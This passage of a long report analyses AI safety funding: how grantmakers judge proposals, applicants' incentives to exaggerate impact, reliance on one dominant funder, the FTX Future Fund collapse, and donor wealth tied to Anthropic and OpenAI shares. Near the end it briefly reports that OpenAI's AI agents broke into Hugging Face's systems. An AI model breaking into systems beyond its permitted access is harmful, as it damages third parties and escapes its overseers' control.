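Indirect benefits are even harder to assess, and funders rarely measure them. If a researcher joins a company's safety team after her grant, the funder can only know what the grant achieved by estimating whether she would have got the job anyway, and how much better she is at it than the person who would otherwise have had it. Policy research is similarly hard to assess, because a paper's citations are weak evidence of whether it led anyone to make a safer decision.

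Without clear results, a funder may renew a grant for much the same reasons it made the first one. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) renewed its support for Ought, a nonprofit that tried to apply ideas from alignment research in practice, it said its reasoning was largely the same as in the previous round. It liked the approach and the team, and wanted to help Ought rely less on the two sources that supplied nearly all its money. One round was probably too short for Ought to produce much new evidence, so we can't judge from the renewal whether the original decision was good.

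### What funders learn beyond the application

An evaluator can fix a weak project by asking for changes, and the applicant's response reveals something about her judgement. She might agree, for example, to test her probes on a larger model before receiving the second half of her money. But *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out that grantees try to please their funders, so a grantmaker with a mistaken view can make a good project worse. It is also harder to judge the applicant by her plan once the funder has helped to write it.

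Coefficient Giving has better information than most evaluators. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser writes that its staff have watched the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and can see private information about grantees and their impact. When a grant comes up for renewal, they can also compare what the grantee promised with what it did. This gives them an advantage over a part-time manager reading a stranger's proposal, and smaller funders have good reason to ask their opinion. But the advantage applies mainly to people and organisations that Coefficient Giving already knows, and outsiders can't check how much its staff have learned from this information.

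Hazell was wary of people trying to fool him for money, but found the vast majority relatively honest and well-intentioned, despite a few "grifters". An honest applicant can still be wrong about her own project, and her sincerity may make a weak case more persuasive. Hazell also says that even full-time grantmakers cover so many subjects that they often have to defer to others.

If grantmakers could reliably recognise good projects, they would probably agree with each other fairly often. Linch says the Long-Term Future Fund's managers usually agreed, especially about the best grants, but suspects this was partly because the fund had chosen people who think alike. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser reported plenty of disagreement among Open Philanthropy's AI staff about which grants were good enough to fund. The two accounts are compatible if most disagreements concern borderline projects,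 but neither includes figures.

Readers of Linch's post suggested ways to test a fund's ratings. A fund could have several grantmakers independently assess a random sample of its highest-rated proposals and see how often they agree. It could also compare successful applications' ratings with what the projects later achieved, starting with the top quarter. A fund that already keeps numerical scores, as the ARM Fund does, could run the first test with little extra work. The second would take longer, and somebody would have to judge what each project had achieved without knowing its original score.

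## How do these conditions shape the reasons applicants give?

Applicants for AI safety grants have an incentive to claim more than they believe, because evaluators can check little of what they write. When one funder has most of the money, applicants also have an incentive to fit their claims, and sometimes their research, to that funder's views. Applicants and grantmakers have described both pressures, but nobody seems to have measured how much applicants exaggerate.

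### Grand narratives

The fullest account from an applicant is Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023). Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Two of the three asked what impact a project would have "on the world", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked each organisation for its plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

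Her own projects were narrow. One was to test vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional problems. She thought this was more likely to produce useful results than vaguely specified alignment research, but next to a question about the world it felt "small and sad". She felt an urge to make things up and claim far more certainty than she had. Then she wanted to abandon the application, because lying was wrong and her true beliefs seemed too modest to list.

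Questions about what an applicant would do with more money nearly changed one of the projects. While applying to Lightspeed for money to review the research on stimulants, Van Nostrand found herself adding a plan to develop a protocol that people could use to test medication on themselves. She would have been delighted for someone else to develop it but didn't want to do it herself, and she cut the plan before submitting the form. A less careful applicant might have left it in and won a grant for work she didn't want to do. Van Nostrand mostly blames these questions, though she accepts that funders often need the answers.

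Another of her applications said only that the project would improve "epistemics" in effective altruism, meaning how well people there form their beliefs. She got the grant without explaining why that mattered. She felt able to leave the explanation out because she knew roughly how the judges thought and Lightspeed had said it would ask follow-up questions. An outsider with an equally good project wouldn't have known which goals the judges already accepted. Kagan saw known applicants do better at the Long-Term Future Fund because managers had heard of them. Van Nostrand's example suggests that insiders also write better applications, even for a judge who has never met them.

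Some people never apply. A friend of Van Nostrand's organised community events because they enjoyed it, but disliked having to justify the work as reducing the risk of human extinction. Funders try to reach such people by urging everyone to apply, which gives evaluators even more to read.

One commenter replied that applicants will exaggerate their importance wherever funders want the most impact per dollar, whatever the application form looks like, and that funders can counter this by rewarding careful estimates. Another argued that how easily an applicant can tell a grand story is evidence of the project's potential impact, since monitoring wastewater for new pandemics obviously could matter to the whole world, while testing a few vegans probably couldn't.

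Van Nostrand answered that a good understanding of the problem, which the project keeps correcting, is worth more than a grand vision, and that funders who reward vision will get more people who understand the problem poorly. For example, she couldn't have given an accurate impact story when she applied for funding for her vegan project. Its main effect came through an article she wrote about iron, after which some prominent effective altruists got tested on their own initiative. When she applied, she didn't know that iron deficiency would stand out, and she would have been uncomfortable promising to influence people by writing.

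Van Nostrand also reported a case that counts against her view. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported a project whose applicant named an intermediate goal and left the fund's managers to decide whether they valued it. That applicant was fairly well connected, so the case doesn't show that an applicant without connections could do the same. Van Nostrand said she had no idea how representative her discomfort was.

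Several of her suggested remedies would take little effort. For example, funders could ask applicants to estimate a project's outcome at the 5th, 50th and 99th percentiles, so that they could describe the best case without presenting it as the likely one.

Some funders agree that the pressure exists. Lightcone Commons, whose parent organisation developed the software behind Lightspeed Grants, says that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial, and that they may have to approach dozens of funders and reframe the project for each. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in describing the usual process as bad because it offers donors a shared application system as the remedy.

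### Exaggeration in university research

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) studied the same problem in universities. It examined what 50 academics in the UK and Australia thought of "pathway to impact" statements, in which applicants describe the future social and economic benefits of their research. The study found that embellishing these statements was normal. According to Times Higher Education, the academics held senior positions at two research-intensive universities and spoke anonymously, and some had also reviewed such statements.

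The blog Research Whisperer (2018) quotes a professor who called it "virtually impossible to write an (Australian Research Council) grant now without lying". In The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, Chubb and Watermeyer report that several interviewees felt they were creating "falsehoods", particularly when a project had no obvious impact. Others described their predictions of impact as "charades" or "made up stories".

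These admissions are frank, but they come from interviews at two universities. They don't show how large the exaggerations were or whether exaggerating won anyone a grant. By January 2020, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, was planning to drop the statements (Watermeyer, 2020, *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?*).

AI safety differs from this setting in two ways. First, the UK system always gave research excellence more weight than impact, according to Fast Track Impact (2018), which trains researchers. The ARM Fund lists a clear theory of change first among its criteria, so an applicant there may lose more by being modest about impact. Second, a historian may have to invent a social benefit, but a researcher who wants to detect sabotage by AI systems has an obvious one and is more likely to exaggerate its size or probability than to make it up.

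### When claims cost little and evaluation is noisy

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews economic models in which researchers know more about their projects than the funder does and care mainly about getting the money. In these models, researchers overstate their projects' merit if the funder relies entirely on what they write.

In one of the models, the funder can stop this by checking strong claims just often enough that a false one does no better than an honest, modest one. Suppose a funder supports 60% of applicants who claim a large impact and 20% of those who claim a small one. It needs to check 40% of the large claims, the difference between the two rates. Out of 100 applicants who truthfully claim a large impact, the funder checks 40 and supports them all, then supports 20 of the other 60 without checking. An applicant who makes the claim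 falsely can get money only as one of those 20, so her chance is 20%, the same as if she had been honest.

This works because each check in the model reveals everything the applicant knows. An evaluator who lacks technical knowledge might catch only half of the false claims. Then, even if the funder checks all 100 applicants and supports 60% of those who pass, an applicant who makes a false claim has a 30% chance of support, compared with 20% if she is honest. Removing her incentive to exaggerate would require the evaluator to get better at recognising false claims, not to spend more hours checking.

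Poor evaluation also changes who applies. In a model by Adda and Ottaviani that Carnehl and colleagues describe, researchers know roughly how good their projects are, and apply only if their chance of success is worth the effort. Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying, so a researcher applies only if her chance is above 10%. If her project is weak, she might have a 3% chance with a careful evaluator and not apply, but a 15% chance with a hurried one and apply. Adda and Ottaviani tested the model using a change in how the European Research Council divided its budget between fields, and found support for it.

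The effort of applying also deters weak applicants, and AI safety funders have cut that effort sharply. Astronomers in one survey spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, whereas BlueDot's form for a small grant takes about 15 minutes. Short forms save good applicants a lot of wasted work, but evaluators then have to do more of the sorting.

This could get worse, as the invented numbers from the discussion of convincing stories show. There, 20 of 100 proposals were strong, and a proposal with a convincing story had a 27% chance of being one of them. If hasty evaluation attracts another 80 weak proposals with equally convincing stories, that chance falls to 16%. An evaluator who had three hours for each application would then have one hour and forty minutes, which would make evaluation even hastier.

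Some of this effort at persuasion is useful. People with better ideas may find it easier to write an impressive proposal, so a funder can learn something from the polish. Writing can also improve the research, because an applicant who has to explain her plan may notice a flaw in it. But part of the advantage goes to people who are just good at writing applications, which resembles Van Nostrand's complaint about cultural knowledge.

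Polished writing is also becoming less informative because AI can produce it. In 2023, a commenter told Van Nostrand that they had used ChatGPT to write the mission statement for a database because they found that harder than building the software. The commenter had spent almost a year on the subject and already knew what the database was for, but Van Nostrand was still alarmed, because the same tool can make an applicant seem to understand a problem when she doesn't. Models have improved a lot since then. If anyone can get a persuasive impact story in a few minutes, an evaluator can't learn much about the applicant from its quality.

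### Writing for one dominant funder

The incentives described so far would exist even if a hundred equal funders shared the money. To see what concentration adds, suppose an applicant can frame her project in a way that one funder likes and the others dislike. The framing raises her chance with the one funder by ten percentage points and lowers it by ten with everyone else. If we weight each funder by its share of the money, and call the favoured funder's share *s*, her average chance changes by:

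10 × *s* − 10 × (1 − *s*)

The gain from this framing is positive only when *s*, Coefficient Giving's share, is above one half. That share was an estimated 72% in 2025 and is an estimated 54% in 2026, so the gain would have been 4.4 points in 2025 and would be 0.8 points now. Across the plausible range for the 2026 share, 50% to 62%, the gain runs from zero to 2.4 points.

The loss with other funders need not equal the gain. The table keeps the gain at ten points and varies the loss.

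| Loss with every other funder | Share above which the framing pays | Net change in 2025 (72%) | Net change in 2026 (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17% | +6.6 points | +4.5 points |
| 10 points | 50% | +4.4 points | +0.8 points |
| 20 points | 67% | +1.6 points | −3.8 points |

Applicants can therefore gain from pleasing Coefficient Giving even when it has much less than half of the money, as long as other funders mind only a little. Applicants would not gain from pleasing the OpenAI Foundation alone if the loss were two points, because its expected share in 2026 is about 13%. A framing that other funders strongly dislike was worth using in 2025 but no longer is.

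An applicant's incentive to write for Coefficient Giving depends on who might realistically fund her. The researcher with the probes would probably try smaller funders first, so her incentive is weaker. An organisation that needs $10 million a year has few other funders to approach, and Coefficient Giving may account for well over 54% of the money it could hope to raise.

The calculation assumes that every funder sees the same framing. Usually an applicant can write a separate version for each, so appealing to one doesn't hurt her chances with the others. Our researcher could tell a technical funder that her probes will show how language models represent deception, a policy funder that they could inform safety standards, and a funder of career training that the grant would prepare her for a job. All three statements might be true. This tailoring takes more work as the number of funders rises,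 which Lightcone Commons complains about, so dividing the money among fifty donors could easily add to that work.

She can't tailor the research in the same way, because she will carry out only one version. She may prefer to study why probes fail when a model is trained further, while the dominant funder wants tests on commercial coding tools. She then has to choose between them, and the formula applies to the research itself. She may well change the project if one funder holds most of the money, whereas with fifty funders of different tastes she could do the work she thinks best and look for one who agrees.

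A researcher who follows a funder's preferences will do more useful work if the funder understands the field better than she does. But researchers can also misread what a funder wants. A UK psychologist quoted by Fast Track Impact said, "I'm doing shit research because I thought that's what they wanted". The psychologist may have been wrong, since excellence counted for more than impact. Such a mistake matters more when one funder dominates, because it could mislead many researchers at once and they have few other funders to try.

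### Whether a dominant funder can punish exaggeration

A large funder has a better chance of keeping applicants honest, because they will need it again. In another model that Carnehl and colleagues review, a funder supports every researcher once, then supports only those who delivered results. Researchers who expect to have more good ideas do the work they promised, since they have future grants to lose. The threat of losing grants doesn't deter researchers who don't expect to come back, and it is weaker when researchers can go to other funders.

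Suppose our researcher could raise her chance of a $60,000 grant by ten percentage points with a false claim, a gain worth $6,000 on average. She hopes to raise another $200,000 later from various funders, in proportion to their shares of the money. There is a 10% chance that the funder will discover the claim was false and never support her again. Her expected loss is $10,800 if that funder has 54% of the money, which is more than she gains by lying, but only $1,000 if it has 5%. With these numbers, any funder with more than 30% of the money could deter her.

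Small funders can get the same effect by telling each other about dishonest applicants, which is easy because AI safety funders have overlapping staff. Mistaken accusations would also spread this way. Coefficient Giving has less need to ask other funders because it can consult its own long record of past grants.

A funder can only punish false claims that somebody can eventually disprove. It can check the researcher's claim that her probes already work on a particular model. But if she says her paper may persuade a company to take monitoring seriously, nobody is likely to prove her wrong, and her reputation will probably survive even if nothing comes of it. A dominant funder may therefore discourage plain falsehoods while leaving people free to make large, vague claims that fit its views, including many claims about indirect impact.

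### Calls that supply the reasons

A funder's request for proposals shows applicants which reasons the funder already accepts. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, starred eight of 21 research areas as favourites and marked three with a dagger to warn that the bar for them would be high. It also explained the funder's two main motivations, which were to find safety techniques for AI agents of near-human ability and techniques that would still work on far more capable systems. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to these motivations.

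The probe project matches one area of the call almost word for word. That area, activation monitoring, covered tests of how useful probes are for catching harmful behaviour by language models. It had no star, but a starred area on practical uses of methods that look inside a model also included probing. The researcher could have moved from an ordinary topic to a favourite one by presenting the same experiments as a practical use of interpretability. In 2026 she could have reworked the text again for Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, which covered research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI.

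When applicants repeat the funder's reasons, the evaluator learns that they have read the call for proposals, but can't tell whether they would have thought of those reasons themselves or could defend them. The evaluator may also find the case unusually convincing, since the funder already believes it. Applicants who follow the funder's list of subjects will reinforce its bias towards those the evaluators already know.

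Yet a public list also helps the outsiders Van Nostrand worried about. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" a topic to apply, and they could read in the call which goals needed no further defence. Without it, only people who knew the grantmakers would have known this.

Calls can also bring in better research. Max Nadeau, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, says Mendel's help in writing the sections on interpretability and theory attracted better proposals than Nadeau could have alone. But Nadeau was judging a colleague's work while encouraging people to join the team. It's also hard to know how much of the improvement was in the research and how much was in applicants' ability to describe it the way evaluators preferred.

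Evidence from medical research suggests that it is harder to change what researchers study than how they describe it. Myers (2020), as summarised by Carnehl and colleagues, studied the US National Institutes of Health's calls for applications on specific subjects. Scientists were much more likely to respond when a call resembled their earlier research, and the institutes had to offer more money to get as many applications as in their open competition. But those scientists could apply to the open competition instead. AI safety researchers have fewer alternatives, and many are early in their careers and have little previous work to build on, so a call may influence them more.

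The reasons in a call may not come from an experienced grantmaker. MATS says that a fellow working with Coefficient Giving might draft a section of a future call after reviewing the literature and collecting opinions from many outside experts. Those experts could show the fellow what the team has missed, but applicants will see only the version that the funder accepts.

### Whether funders discourage ambitious research

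The topics Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger included new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems. In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun complained more generally that jobs and funding were "biased against research ambition", and praised people who had tried ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. He said AI companies push researchers towards problems that matter to the companies now. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical work, but thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out exactly how a neural network computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because it took up so many people. He couldn't think of an ambitious direction that he wanted funders to encourage more. Coefficient Giving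 funds Redwood generously, so he may not notice obstacles that a newcomer would face.

Braun replied that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. Coefficient Giving seemed to be working on the problem, and Braun thought more varied funding would help too. Braun later explained that the post was meant to thank researchers, and that grantmakers might not be able to fix something that probably happens in every field.

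Nadeau then said that Coefficient Giving had made around $40 million in grants over the previous year to people who knew the existing alignment literature well and were using mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety. That is about 10% of what it gave in 2025, or 4% of what it expects to give in 2026. Nadeau said that the $40 million limits how strong the bias could be but doesn't settle the question. Nadeau also said that mathematical work is only one kind of ambitious research, and that Coefficient Giving would like to fund more of it.

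Nadeau is right to be cautious. We would need to know how many ambitious proposals Coefficient Giving turned down, and how many researchers chose a safer topic without asking. The $40 million does show that some ambitious work can get money. A commenter on the thread thought such work could be funded but had to meet a higher standard, and considered that reasonable.

Another commenter linked the problem to scarce expertise, saying that ambitious proposals are often so hard to follow that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate them, and that those people have strong opinions and better uses for their time. The commenter was 80% confident of this but had never been present for a funding decision on such a project. Braun, however, had heard that top interpretability researchers get far fewer questions about proposals than they could handle. If so, funders could get more help from them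 by asking.

Grant length also matters. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which a funder that wants risky research has to tolerate early failure and reward success much later. In a survey of American professors, longer grants encouraged riskier projects, but only among those with long-term job security. Someone living on a six-month grant would be taking a large personal risk with a project that might produce no results for three years.

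Van Nostrand and Braun are talking about different parts of an application when they seem to disagree about whether funders want ambition. Van Nostrand felt pressure to make ambitious claims about a project's consequences, which evaluators can rarely check. Braun is concerned with ambitious research, in which evaluators will find it hard to see progress. An applicant who responds to both pressures would propose a familiar experiment that she can finish on time, then say that it could help prevent a catastrophe. The probe project is rather like this. Its combination of low-risk methods and high stakes is what we would expect from these incentives, though it may still be good research.

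### Projects that the funder designs

In active grantmaking, the funder may have already made the case for a project's impact before the applicant hears of it. A founder recruited this way has less need to exaggerate, because the grantmaker already believes in the project, but she also has a reason to keep her doubts to herself, because she might lose the offer if she says the project won't work. The grantmaker could then mistake her silence for independent agreement.

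The senior staff who approve the grant also rely on the case made by the grantmaker, who is now arguing for a project they designed themselves. The senior staff could make one more call to ask the founder separately what she thinks is most likely to go wrong.

Encouragement from a funder can also correct an applicant who is too modest, as Mendel's did for the founders of Theorem. Van Nostrand felt a similar push to expand while writing about stimulants, but she was filling in a form alone and could only guess what the funder wanted. Theorem's founders could discuss the larger plan with Mendel and turn it down.

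In *What's wrong with grantmaking* (July 2026), Sophie Kim points out that a single application now combines three jobs: diagnosing what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and finding someone who can run it. Most people are not good at all three. Kim proposes that strategists diagnose the gaps and specialists turn them into detailed plans, which funders would publish. Applicants would then only have to show that they could carry out a particular plan.

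This would remove most of the impact story from our researcher's application. She would apply to run a published study of probes, and the funder would look at her earlier work and technical skill, which are easier to verify than a prediction about what AI companies will do. She could still exaggerate her abilities, but she would have no reason to promise that the study would have a large impact.

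The strategists would have to make that case instead, and they might exaggerate too, especially if they earned a fee for each plan a funder accepted. A funder could examine one plan closely before twenty people applied to run it, whereas now it may read twenty different arguments and check none of them properly. But people often work harder on their own ideas, and a researcher who noticed an odd result in her experiments may know about a gap that no strategist has seen. Funders would need to keep an open application form for projects like hers. If one funder chose most of the published plans, its views would also shape the research more directly than any call for proposals does now.

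## What are the risks of depending on one source of wealth?

A field that relies on one fortune can lose funding if the fortune disappears or if its owner no longer wants to pay for part of the work. Both have happened in AI safety. Another risk is growing because more of the field's donors now own shares in the companies whose AI systems it studies.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

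Some grantees never got the money the fund had promised them. Others had received it but might have to give it back, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover recent payments. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Suppose the researcher with the probes had started her six-month project in mid-September 2022 with a $60,000 grant from the Future Fund, half of it paid in advance. Her $30,000 would have run out in mid-December, about five weeks after the collapse. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, so if she had applied there immediately, she could have had an answer shortly before her money ran out. But many other people were in the same position.

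The remaining funders had to deal with these requests while they worked out how much money the field had left. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but also paused most new commitments to long-term causes until the end of January 2023 and then raised its funding bar. If 300 stranded grantees had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in one year, with no extra staff, the average time available for each application would have fallen from 3.1 hours to 2.3.

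The fund's rapid growth made the damage worse. One forum commenter recalled that many people had quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the money appeared, and a few months later found more people competing for the same funding as before. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they would regret, but had no data.

Open Philanthropy could help because most of its money came from Facebook shares, which did not depend on FTX. Its help saved some projects but left the field more dependent on it than before.

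### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas

Good Ventures still had plenty of money in June 2024, when it announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours listed what it had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and organisations associated with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. His list also included many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of seeming to be influenced by an American funder.

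A cut that is small for the donor can be very large for a grantee. Todd estimated that many organisations in the field got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. Such an organisation with a $2 million annual budget would have to replace $1.6 million if Good Ventures dropped it, probably by asking the same few donors as the other dropped grantees.

Moskovitz said that supporting an area took his and Tuna's attention and exposed them to criticism, as well as costing money. He declined to explain individual decisions because he thought critics would find something new to attack in each explanation. Good Ventures also faces legal limits because it is a private foundation. It can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

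Critics mostly accepted that donors may spend their money as they like, but they objected to the lack of clarity. One commenter argued that a funder this important should state plainly what it won't support, so that others can adjust. Somebody who cares about a neglected area might then take a well-paid job and donate to that area, instead of starting an organisation that Good Ventures will never fund.

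Muehlhauser replied to such criticism in late 2024. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. His team advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and over the previous year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures into work on catastrophic risks. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He also said his team had looked for good right-of-centre projects for years and found only a few, although millions of dollars were available for them.

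These other donors replaced some of the lost money, but Muehlhauser acknowledged that they turned down most of his team's recommendations. One critic guessed that most projects Open Philanthropy liked but couldn't take to Good Ventures never found another funder, though the critic said it would not be very surprising if 60% had. The critic also said that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI governance. The critic's figure covered all causes, including global health, and the critic admitted that the share for AI governance could be substantially lower. Neither published the amounts needed to calculate the share.

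The withdrawals also made Open Philanthropy's decisions harder to interpret. If an adviser's staff like a project but the adviser's main donor doesn't, the applicant gets the same rejection as if the staff had thought it was poor. The critic said staff had insisted until late 2023 that it would be very strange for Open Philanthropy to turn down a grant that most of them considered far better than average. Muehlhauser doubted that this had ever been true, and said that staff had never decided by majority vote. Either way, other funders should now ask whether a refusal came from the adviser or the donor before treating it as evidence about the project.

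Coefficient Giving has since estimated that the AI safety opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting those donors, but if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the field's best projects are short of money because of Good Ventures' limits.

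### The new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Its employees can also pledge shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. The company has also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

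The largest charitable stake in OpenAI already belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation reported earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

The table values the Anthropic shares at the price on 23 November and shows what would be left after an 80% fall.

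| Source | Value ($ billion) | After an 80% fall | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 118 | 24 | Sales restricted for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 15 | No timetable announced |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | 70 | 14 | Sales mostly restricted for up to 180 days |
| OpenAI Foundation | 130 to 220 | 26 to 44 | Already making grants |

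The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's listing documents call them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will still control the money.

Nobody knows how much money will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge in January as a response to AI's economic consequences. Anthropic's main example of how its fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the company intends to keep its own safety research inside the business. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for large donations, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

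If the three Anthropic sources gave everything away evenly over ten years and only 5% went to AI safety, the field would get $1.3 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. If the share price fell 80%, the same 5% would be about $260 million a year.

Funders are already planning around this wealth. Berger told the news site Semafor that AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both companies listed (cited in Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). He has also said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. If grantees hire people in expectation of money that doesn't arrive, they could repeat the experience of 2022.

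### How far existing donors depend on AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In early 2025, they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

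Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing on social media, claims that the nonprofit that owns the Anthropic shares is the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass says the shares grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and now make up most of the foundation's portfolio. That growth is plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose from about $62 billion in March 2025 to roughly $1 trillion before the listing, but it doesn't show who owns the shares or what else the foundation has. If Bass is right, an 80% fall in Anthropic's price would cost the foundation at least 40% of its assets. If another nonprofit owns the shares, the foundation might lose much less.

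The couple's older fortune may not offer full protection either. It came largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now builds advanced AI, so any Meta shares they have kept could also lose value if investors lost confidence in AI.

Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. That was the total from all the investors, so we can't tell from it how large Tallinn's own stake was or how much of his present wealth is in AI companies. The people behind two of the field's most important funders have invested in Anthropic, but we don't know what share of their giving depends on it.

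### Why many donors may behave as one

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in the donation programme. If all the participants gave equal amounts to AI safety, the effective number of funders among them would be about 2,650. The value of their donations would still depend on one company's share price, even though the funding would look very diverse by this measure.

The company's match increases this dependence because Anthropic pays it in its own shares. An employee who pledges $1 million of shares and gets the 3-to-1 match has $4 million for charity. If the price falls by 80% before anyone sells, $800,000 is left. She may also have lost her job or most of her savings, and might give less from her salary.

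Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, when the sales restrictions end. If the price falls before then, they will all lose money together, and if it holds up, charities may get thousands of offers within a few months. The new donors have demanding jobs and no experience of evaluating research, so they will probably turn to the few advisers that already know the field. Pollard describes Coefficient Giving as especially well placed to direct the new donations. Its judgement could then shape even more of the field, although the money would come from thousands of people.

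Some employees care most about animals or global poverty, and one of the founders plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Individual donors can also support lobbying that a private foundation can't. But donors whose wealth is in the same shares will have to cut their giving at the same time if the price falls, even if they support very different causes.

Much of this dependence could be temporary. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they can choose charities later. Once the fund has sold the shares and bought other investments, a fall in Anthropic's share price would do little harm. However, these funds don't have to pay out money each year, so grantees may not receive any for years.

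### A field's budget after an 80% fall

Suppose a field receives $1 billion a year and each donor gives away a fixed percentage of its wealth. Suppose AI shares then fall by 80% while other investments keep their value.

| Donors | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal donors, all with AI shares | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| Ten equal donors, six with AI shares | $1,000 million | $520 million |
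| Two equal donors, one with AI shares | $1,000 million | $600 million |

In the second case, the six donors with AI shares can give only $120 million of their original $600 million, but the other four still give $400 million. Two donors with different kinds of wealth protect the budget better than ten whose wealth is all in AI. The effective number of funders does not account for the kind of wealth they hold, so it would be 10 in the first case and 2 in the last.

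Donors can make the fall more gradual by basing their giving on their average wealth over three years. In the first case, the budget would drop to $733 million in the year of the crash, $467 million in the next and $200 million in the third. Grantees would have time to finish projects and find other work for their staff, but the budget would end up as low as it would have without averaging.

The example probably understates the risk to wealth held elsewhere, because a crash in AI shares would also lower the value of other companies. If other investments lost 20%, the mixed group of ten donors would have $440 million left instead of $520 million. But AI shares don't always move together. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose by about 6% after good news for the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic fell by 1.4%.

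The reason the shares fall also matters. If AI progress has stalled, the field's work may be less urgent. If a serious accident has frightened investors, or one company has lost its market to more reckless competitors, safety researchers may have more work to do while their donors have less money to give.

If Anthropic's share price fell from a very high level, the field might still be richer than it is today. After an 80% fall from the price on 23 November, the charitable shares in Anthropic would be worth more than $50 billion, about 28 times what the thirteen main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. A fall would be most dangerous for organisations that had already hired people and signed leases on the assumption that the boom would last.

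### Are evaluators of AI companies independent?

Some grantees judge companies their donors own shares in. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". One of Stan's examples is Redwood Research. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and another organisation to investigate. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in a competitor of OpenAI.

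It isn't obvious which way this would bias Redwood. A harsh report on OpenAI might help a donor who owned Anthropic shares by sending customers to Anthropic, but it might also lead to regulation that hurt both companies. Critics had earlier suggested that poorly controlled conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy might partly explain its large grants to Redwood. That criticism concerns how Redwood got its money and is not evidence that a donor changed what Redwood found.

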